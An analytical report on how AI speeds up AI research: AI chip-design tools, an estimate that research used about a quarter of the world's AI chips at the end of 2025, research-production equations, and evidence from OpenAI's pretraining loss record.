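Nvidia has had clearer success with narrower problems. Each time it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. Dally says this took eight engineers about 10 months, and that an AI system called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, with results at least as good. Another system, PrefixRL, designed a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers that is 25% smaller than one from standard tools. These are Nvidia's own measurements, but area is easy to measure. The effect on a whole chip is much smaller. For example, if such adders occupied 2% of a chip, shrinking them by a quarter would free 0.5% of its area.

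AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, simplified an arithmetic circuit in a TPU by removing unnecessary bits. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, lists this among the few direct uses of language models to design AI chips. DeepMind acknowledged that standard design software would have removed the same bits later, so the change may not have improved the finished chip.

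Nvidia's cuLitho moves mask calculations from CPUs to AI chips. Nvidia claims that 350 systems built around H100s can replace 40,000 CPU systems. TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, was using the software in production by 2024. Most of the gain comes from running existing calculations on faster hardware, although Nvidia has also added generative AI. If each of the 350 systems has eight H100s, the lithography computing estimated above would need only about 2,500 to 11,000 H100s, which is less than 0.4% of the five developers' research compute.

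The newest tools are agents that write and test a design themselves. The start-up Verkor built one called Design Conductor, which produced a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. By May 2026, a new version had spent 80 hours designing a circuit that speeds up part of a language model's work. Krishna and colleagues, who work at Verkor, laid the circuit out for an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can set after manufacture. Its clock speed was 125 megahertz, less than a tenth of an H100's. The team had too few simulation servers to test it on a full-size model with more than 64 tokens (word fragments) of text, and nobody has manufactured it as a chip of its own.

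*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that another agent-designed processor, Frostbite, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core. The company obtained this result from tests before manufacture. On the 15 tasks for which AI had not tuned the software, the ratio was 3.83.

OpenAI has gone further and made a chip for inference, called Jalapeño. It went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and OpenAI credits its own models with part of that speed. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members. Both periods are shorter than the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give as normal. But nobody knows how long the project would have taken without AI, and Tom's Hardware found it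 unclear how extensively the companies had used it. In November 2026, OpenAI added that its models had optimised some of the circuits used in the finished chip.

Independent tests show more modest results. Wang and colleagues ran four coding agents through 9,136 attempts to build circuits for language models or to speed up circuits that were already correct. Their overall score multiplies the success rates on the two tasks. The best agents, using Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100, the score an agent would get by succeeding half the time at each task. When the researchers retested 69 passing designs with new data and conditions, 45 failed. In a harder test from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

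The agents needed 6.5 hours of work per accepted design when a failed test showed them the first wrong value in the circuit's memory, compared with 13.4 hours when it showed only wrong outputs. One full check of a medium-sized design took 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours could run at most four. Faster agents will therefore increase the demand for ordinary servers to check their work.

Design companies are now selling such agents. Synopsys announced a chip-design model with OpenAI in September 2026, and Downing reports that seven Synopsys design agents were due for general release by the end of the year. TSMC previewed an AI design kit in November (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*). It is too early to know how much time these tools will save.

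### The two hardware loops and their delays

The chip-technology loop takes years. Suppose design takes 24 months, and making, testing and installing the first chips takes another 12. If AI halves the design time, the whole process shrinks from 36 months to 24, and even if AI cuts the design time to nothing, the process still takes 12. Companies release chips more often because several teams work on successive generations at once, but that doesn't shorten the wait for any one improvement. Chips designed with better tools from late 2026 will mostly reach data centres in 2028 or later.

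A better chip spreads quickly once it is on sale. At the rate the world's AI computing capacity grew in the year to mid-2026, more than 60% of it is less than a year old.

This is also why a small amount of design computing can matter a lot. Buyers spent about $200 billion on AI chips in 2025, so getting 1% more computing for the same price would be worth about $2 billion a year. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of designing a whole chip at over $400 million, and computing is only part of that. If every AI chip running at the end of 2025 had been 10% faster, the world would have gained 1.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, at least as much computing as Anthropic had. But everyone who buys the faster chips benefits, so the gain increases the computing available for research and for other uses, such as advertising, and doesn't change the share used for research.

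In the chip-production loop, revenue from AI can pay for more chips and factories, or AI can help run the factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that this loop has stronger evidence behind it than the software loop, because AI companies' revenue has grown at least as fast as their computing. It also reports that loops of this kind may take 5 to 20 years rather than a few months. One reason is that factories take years to build. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

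More computing does little to shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory or make chips in it. Concrete has to set, and the few companies that make chip-printing machines have long backlogs. In a finished factory, a wafer spends roughly three months going through hundreds of steps, and heating or etching it takes the same time however many servers the factory has. Faster mask calculations can save a week or two before the first wafer of a new design, but not on later wafers, which reuse the same masks. Developing a new process is also slow because engineers have to run test wafers through the machines and wait for the results.

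Computing can help more by reducing waste. If better control of the machines raises the share of working chips on each wafer from 60% to 66%, the factory makes 10% more working chips without any new construction. This is probably the fastest way for AI to increase chip production, but the gains are limited because the share can't exceed 100%.

Intel's history shows that more computing does not guarantee success in chip manufacturing. Its computing capacity for tape-out work, which includes mask calculations, grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024. In the same period, Intel lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC, and its 10-nanometre process reached large-scale production in 2019, about three years late. Much of the extra capacity was needed just to keep up with the calculations, which get harder with each new process.

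Over longer periods, the returns to investment in chips have been very high. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. It summarises the research as a fivefold gain for each doubling of investment, but its figures work out to nearly five doublings, or about 27-fold. Those gains came from 40 years of new factories and processes, so they are a poor guide to what a sudden doubling of investment would achieve in one or two years.

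## An estimate of the world's research share

At the end of 2025, research probably used a little over a quarter of the world's running AI chips and 5 to 9% of all computing, depending on the unit. Nobody has published such a figure, so this estimate combines the developers' chip counts with their spending splits and fills the gaps with assumptions.

### The five developers

OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research in 2025. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 0.87 million, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.9 million. Anthropic's research share of 60% comes to 0.71 million of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

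Google DeepMind's split has to be estimated from indirect evidence. If Alphabet spent half of its $16.76 billion for shared AI research on computing, at $1 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would have paid for 0.96 million H100-equivalents for the whole year. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation with a slightly lower price and gets just over a million, which it says may be too high.

The division of Google's chips also suggests a lower number. At the median inputs, DeepMind had about 0.97 million H100-equivalents outside the cloud business, and these also ran the Gemini app and the AI-written answers in Google Search. If those products took 0.17 million, 0.80 million remained for research.

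The estimate assumes a research share of 70% for Meta Superintelligence Labs. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. The cluster made up about 40% of the 248,000 H100-equivalents its AI division then had, and the division also ran experiments on other chips. The division sold very little, but Meta's free assistant must have used some of the remaining chips.

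The estimate of SpaceXAI's research share is slightly better supported. SpaceX's share-sale filing, which Epoch AI analysed, shows that infrastructure and cloud costs rose by $1.44 billion for AI research in 2025 and by $412 million for serving customers. Research accounted for 78% of the combined increase. These costs include those of the social network X and exclude depreciation of SpaceX's own GPUs, so the estimate uses a rounder 75%.

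| Developer, end of 2025 | Chips in use (million H100-equivalents) | Research part | Research compute (million H100-equivalents) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.6–1.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 51% | 0.80 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 60% | 0.71 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.4–1.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 75% | 0.48 | 0.4–0.6 |
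| Total | 6.15 | 58% | 3.56 | 3.0–4.4 |

Each developer's range combines Epoch AI's interval for the developer's chips with a judgement about how far off the estimated research share could be. The range for the total is narrower than the sum of the developers' ranges because the errors are assumed to be independent and to partly cancel out.

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running, the five developers' research used 22% of the world's AI chips. If only 12 million were running, DeepMind and Meta's laboratory would also have had fewer working chips, so research would have used about 3.3 million, or 27%. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), one million H100-equivalents would let a laboratory do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

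### Other developers, universities and chip design

Some of the roughly 8.3 million running H100-equivalents outside the five developers and the internal work of Google and Meta are also used to improve AI. Renting one H100-equivalent at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, so research spending in 2025 would have covered about 11,000 at MiniMax and about 21,000 at Z.ai. Twenty companies using the average of those two amounts would use about 0.3 million. Microsoft, Amazon and the largest Chinese technology companies probably each use more than that average, and universities and public laboratories add a little.

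The central case assumes that a tenth of the 8.3 million chips, or 0.83 million, went to research. The low case assumes a twentieth. The high case assumes a fifth, but of only 5 million chips, because it also assumes slow installation.

Chip design and manufacturing run mostly on ordinary servers, so they count only towards the shares of all computing. The table's electricity figures assume that, in the three cases, AI chips and chip-design servers draw 60%, 80% or 100% of their full power, and a megawatt powers 1,010, 880 or 750 H100-equivalents.

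| End of 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by the five developers (million H100-equivalents) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Research by others (million H100-equivalents) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| AI chips running (million H100-equivalents) | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| **Research share of AI chips** | **21%** | **27%** | **43%** |
| Chip design and manufacturing (million H100-equivalents) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
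| All computing, rated 8-bit speed (million H100-equivalents) | 48 | 48 | 44 |
| **Share of all computing, by rated speed** | **7%** | **9%** | **12%** |
| Electricity for AI research and chip work (TWh a year) | 21 | 44 | 84 |
| Electricity for all computing (TWh a year) | 775 | 820 | 830 |
| **Share of all computing, by electricity** | **3%** | **5%** | **10%** |

The high case is best read as an outer limit because it combines large research budgets at the five developers, a lot of research elsewhere and slow installation.

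The choice of unit affects the result more than any of the inputs does. Chip design and manufacturing make up about 1% of the central result by rated speed but a fifth of it by electricity. The central research share of all computing drops to about 1.5% when measured by 32-bit speed, and rises to between 16 and 25% when measured by operations actually done, if research chips are as busy as other AI chips.

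### Which inputs move the answer most

The share of the 8.3 million chips used by smaller developers and universities is the least-known input and has the largest effect on the estimate. If they used a twentieth of the chips, the research share of AI chips would be 25%, and if they used a fifth, it would be 33%. The range for DeepMind moves the estimate from 25 to 31%, and the range for Meta's laboratory moves it from 26 to 31%. An installation delay of two quarters would raise the central estimate to 32%.

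Far more is known about OpenAI and Anthropic, but each changes the result by only about two percentage points in either direction. A good count of the chips not yet traced would therefore improve the world estimate more than knowing OpenAI's exact split.

Errors that affect every developer in the same direction won't cancel out. If the research part were ten percentage points lower at all five developers, the world share would be 24%, and if it were ten points higher, 31%. The spending splits could cause such an error. Half the money buys half the chips only if research and customers use hardware at the same price, and a company might well put customers on older, cheaper chips and keep the newest for training.

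Another source of error is that the splits for OpenAI and Anthropic cover spending over the whole of 2025, but the chip counts are for 31 December. If OpenAI's research share fell steadily from 74% in mid-2024 to 50% in mid-2025 and kept falling at the same rate, it was 38% by the end of 2025. OpenAI would then have had 0.66 million H100-equivalents for research instead of 0.87 million, and the world's research share would be 26%. The error could also go the other way, because a developer may use a new cluster for a big training run before using it to serve customers.

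Fast growth limits this problem because most of a year's spending comes late in the year. Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes. If it spent $6.8 billion over the whole year, about two-thirds of that came in the second half, so the annual split mostly reflects those months.

Records of chip use would be a better basis for this estimate than spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job's purpose and GPU-hours and publish the totals. They argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and the company plans to let outside evaluators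 monitor such figures from inside the company.

### Why OpenAI's falling research part did not shrink its place in the world

Research made up a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. But the company's research compute still roughly tripled, as did the world's stock of AI chips.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (million H100-equivalents) | 0.38 | 1.74 | 4.5× |
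| Research part | 74% | 50% | 0.7× |
| OpenAI's research compute (million H100-equivalents) | 0.28 | 0.87 | 3.1× |
| World's running AI chips (million H100-equivalents) | 5.4 | 16 | 3.0× |
| OpenAI's research as a part of the world's AI chips | 5.3% | 5.4% | about 1× |

A company's research uses a constant share of the world's chips if its research compute grows as fast as the world's stock. OpenAI's chip stock grew about one and a half times as fast as the world's in 2025, so the fraction of its compute used for research could fall from 74% to about 48% without reducing its research's share of the world's chips. That fraction fell to about 50%, so the research share of the world's chips held roughly steady even though OpenAI used most of its new chips to serve customers.

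With other inputs, OpenAI's research share of the world's compute looks less steady. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the world's average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. If 2025 matched that average, OpenAI's research compute fell by about 7% relative to the world's. Estimating OpenAI's chips from its cloud spending makes a bigger difference. This method gives OpenAI more chips at the end of 2024, so its research compute grew only 2.2-fold and its research share fell from about 7% to 5%. Correcting for the mismatch of dates has little effect. If research took 62% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 38% a year later, its research compute grew 2.8-fold and the share went from 4.4% to 4.1%. The evidence is consistent with a steady or falling share, and none of it points to a large rise.

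The same arithmetic applies to the five developers together, whose share of the world's running AI chips rose from about 27% to 38% during 2025. No split for 2024 exists for the other four, but if all five had put 74% of their compute into research that year, as OpenAI did, their research would have taken 20% of the world's AI chips. A year later it took 22%, even though research was only 58% of their compute. So a developer that shifts compute towards customers can still take chips away from the rest of the world's uses, and research's share of the world's chips can hold steady or rise while its share of compute falls inside every company.

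### Late 2026

There is less data for 2026. If growth continues at its recent rate and chips take three months to install, about 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of the year.

Judging by their spending, OpenAI and Anthropic will have about 10 million of them. But Epoch AI cites outside predictions that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of electricity by the end of 2026 and infers that their computing capacity will roughly quadruple, which would bring their total to about 12 million. That growth is believable, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter at close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

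The share of this that goes to research is harder to estimate. Anthropic's filing suggests that research took more than half of the company's computing in the first half of 2026, and probably over two-thirds, but OpenAI's split for the year is not known. If research takes between half and two-thirds of the two companies' 10 to 12 million, it uses 5 to 8 million. DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI add about 5 million if their research compute grew as fast as the world's stock, or perhaps 4 million if it grew more slowly. Slower growth is likely for SpaceXAI because SpaceX has rented computing to rivals. Scaling up the central guess for everyone else adds about 2 million.

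The total is 11 to 15 million H100-equivalents, or 26 to 36% of the world's running AI chips. The share is more likely to have risen than fallen from 27% in 2025, but it may not have changed.

Research's share of all computing is rising much faster. If all other machines still provide about 32 million H100-equivalents, the world total will be about 74 million, and research will use 15 to 20% of it, up from 9% a year earlier. Most of this increase would happen even if research kept the same share of AI chips.

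Rated speed may also understate how much more research those chips can do. Using chip sales and tests of how well each chip performs, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Research that relies on agents or reinforcement learning is largely inference and gets much of that extra gain, while a training run limited by arithmetic gets less.

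## How research computing turns into better AI

AI developers use research chips to run experiments that test ideas, to train models, and to run the AI agents that now write much of the code and plan some of the experiments. All three uses need the same chips, so a developer that wants more of one has to cut another or get more hardware.

### Three jobs for the same chips

Suppose a developer has 100,000 research chips and uses 70,000 for experiments, 20,000 for training and 10,000 to run agents. If it moves 10,000 from experiments to agents, it can run twice as many agents, but it has only three experiment chips for each agent chip instead of seven. The agents produce ideas faster but wait longer to test them. Moving the 10,000 to training instead would produce a more capable model, but a larger model usually needs more chips per copy, so the agent chips would run fewer copies.

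A developer can also switch chips from one job to another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. A developer willing to delay its next model can put these copies to work as soon as training ends.

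Coding agents used a tiny share of research compute until recently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. Developers have published almost nothing else about how they divide research compute among the three jobs.

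### The research equation

Economists describe software progress with an equation first used for technology in general. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI, it is:

yearly improvement in software = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. F is research effort, which combines research compute with the labour of people and AI agents, and θ only sets the scale.

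The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort brings only 62% more progress, because some teams try the same things.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, good ideas get harder to find. When φ is 0.3, for example, doubling software quality cuts the percentage growth from the same effort by 38%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

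The software loop works through labour. The number of AI agents a developer can run is its inference compute, multiplied by A and divided by the compute one agent needed at the start. Better software therefore lets the developer run more agents on the same chips, which increases research effort.

### Returns to software research

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half,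 and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

The software loop sustains itself if the return, r, is above a threshold of 1. The return is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and in the equation it equals λ/(1 − φ). If research effort grows in proportion to the number of agents and λ is 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

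The table shows Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five kinds of software, as Forethought reports them, and what each would imply for the loop.

| Software | Return (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 61% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
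| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |

Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, whose 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate is consistent with a loop that slows down. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that the return for language models was at least as high. But the image estimate measures the fall in the computing needed to train a model, while the loop depends mainly on the computing needed to run one. It also measures research effort by counting researchers. If the computing they used grew faster than their number, research effort did too, and the return was lower than the table shows.

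Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort, and because they take both to have tripled each year, they get a return of 1. The estimates of efficiency growth available to them range widely. One study found that efficiency in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, which would give a return of 0.8. Another found tenfold yearly growth across all stages of training, which would give 2.1.

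Tadepalli gets almost the same central figure, 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and adds a second condition. If agents come to need less computing but never learn the tasks only people can do, people remain the bottleneck. If agents learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread over more work. The return on learning new tasks looks higher, at 3.45, so efficiency is the likelier constraint. The loop sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

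Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model helps researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling a model's effective compute added about 4.5 points. If the return is 1, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency and so also adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to make research at least twice as productive, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

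The actual figure was at most about 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, when the company's best models were about 16 points ahead of those of early 2025. At 9% a point, doubling effort in one round raises effort by only 47% in the next. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. Anthropic also reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but that isn't a reliable measure of research productivity either. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that it implies researchers are somewhat more than twice as productive.

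### Compute as a bottleneck

More agents may not mean proportionally more research effort, because their ideas need testing and the chips for experiments are limited. Tadepalli's 49% leaves this problem out. Whitfill and Wu include it by spelling out how effort depends on research compute, K, and labour, L:

F = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows how effort changes when labour grows, compute stays fixed and a is one half.

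| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and adding agents can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The loop could then sustain itself only if φ were above 1. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would also make ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The ceiling can still be high, since at an elasticity of 0.8 research effort could rise up to 16-fold, which would feel like an explosion to people living through it.

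Above 1, labour can replace compute, and the condition is the one from the previous section, r above 1.

If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, between these cases, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1−a), so 1% more compute raises effort by a%. The pace of progress then rises by (a × λ)% for each 1% increase in research compute, which makes a × λ the elasticity of research. The loop now needs a return above 1/(1 − a) to sustain itself, because extra agents supply only part of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies spend efficiently, that puts a at about two-thirds and the required return at 3. Of the five kinds of software in the earlier table, only logic-puzzle solvers reach it. The image-recognition return of 1.4 would produce a self-sustaining loop if labour could easily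 replace compute, but a fading one if the elasticity of substitution were 1.

### What four companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek adjusted their mix of computing and labour as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying a lot more computing per employee, computing and labour are probably good substitutes. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

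Two versions of the equation gave opposite answers. The first measured research compute as the number of operations and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute. The second measured it as the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models and gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

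An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that over several years wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and frontier models come to need 100 times as many operations. Relative to wages, an operation then costs a twentieth as much as before, but a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. Suppose also that the company now spends a larger share of its budget on computing. If we measure computing in operations, the company has shifted its spending towards the input that became cheaper, as it would if computing and labour were substitutes. If we measure computing in experiments, the company has spent more on the input that became more expensive because it couldn't do without it, as it would if the two were complements.

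Random error doesn't explain the gap. Even allowing for the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the first result stays above 1 and the second below it. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can test ideas well enough in small experiments, in which case operations are the right measure, or have to test them at frontier scale, in which case experiments are.

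The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant for the whole decade, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong." The second estimate fits the data almost perfectly, but partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

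The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include sales and office staff, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in each year. They also left out AI labour, which hardly existed before 2025. An agent that can run thousands of small tests overnight may substitute for compute in ways human researchers never did.

### How tight is the bottleneck?

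Small experiments are the main reason to think that computing limits AI research only loosely. If results at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably hold at full scale, a team can run 1,000 small tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed multiple like this raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it. For recursive self-improvement to continue, AI would have to learn to draw reliable conclusions from smaller and smaller tests.

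Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, and Forethought argues that this could let experiments speed up along with everything else. But better software improves frontier models too, so if researchers always have to test at the frontier, doubling software efficiency leaves them with the same number of tests as before. Forethought's argument works better for ideas that researchers can test on a model of fixed ability, since that model needs half as many chips after each doubling.

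Researchers can also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many improvements. Some evidence suggests that AI can help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This gain reaches its limit when every experiment succeeds, and progress then depends on finding ideas with larger effects.

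The best evidence for a tight bottleneck is that some improvements help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in frontier ones. They consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but software quality counts only up to the level of the compute. With 10 units of each, capability is 100. Raising software quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the developer gets more chips.

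Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers knew their compute would keep growing, so they looked for methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, and might find many. This is possible, but no frontier developer has been in that position, so there is little historical evidence of how many they would find.

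Much progress also comes from data, which the equation leaves out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public datasets from the same period. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, at most about a millionth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. Small training runs can therefore detect large gains from data, which is evidence that compute is a loose bottleneck for that kind of research. The gain from designs may be smaller partly because the runs were small, if better designs help most in large models.

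Training time is a separate obstacle. If a new model takes three months to train, agents have to keep running on the old model for those three months, however fast they work. A developer can use its efficiency gains to shorten the run, as Forethought suggests, but the new model will then be less capable than a full-length run would have made it.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which gives a rare view of progress inside a frontier developer. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, analysed the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until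 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

More compute lowers the loss, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling brings at best about the same fall as the one before. The table is based on that best case and shows how much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software quality) would have had to rise in those nine months to produce the observed fall in loss. The required rise depends on how fast effective compute had been growing earlier.

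| Assumed yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Rise needed in nine months |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40-fold |
| 3-fold | 340-fold |
| 10-fold | 200,000-fold |

OpenAI's total capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If it triples in 2026, as its spending suggests, it will have grown about 50-fold in three years. So more chips could explain the whole change only if effective compute in pretraining barely grew before 2026 and OpenAI then used several years' worth of new chips at once.

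Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The break in the trend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. If that research improved software threefold a year, it would multiply the 50-fold rise in chips by nine, for a total of about 450-fold. That would be enough for the table's first two rows without any help from AIs doing research.

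One weakness in this account is that OpenAI did make one very large pretraining run in that period, for GPT-4.5. A backlog of chips and research is still a plausible explanation, and more chips alone are an unlikely one. Better software was probably much of the cause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who also thinks compute efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

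The loss is an incomplete measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, and a model can get better at predicting code without improving as much at other things.

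The same disagreement about causes has arisen over Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports on a METR assessment that Anthropic commissioned. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check that figure.

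The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were still too weak to help much then. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it may have come from adopting the same technique later. If so, Anthropic's faster progress is poor evidence that the software loop has begun to accelerate. Figures for the compute behind each model would help distinguish these explanations, but developers have published very few since 2024.

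## What a rising share would do to the pace of self-improvement

Research can't use more than all the chips there are, so a rising share can multiply research compute only so far. If research takes 20% of the world's AI chips and the share rises to 100%, research compute grows fivefold. After that it can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, it would grow fivefold anyway in:

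ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.609 ÷ 0.916 = 1.76 years

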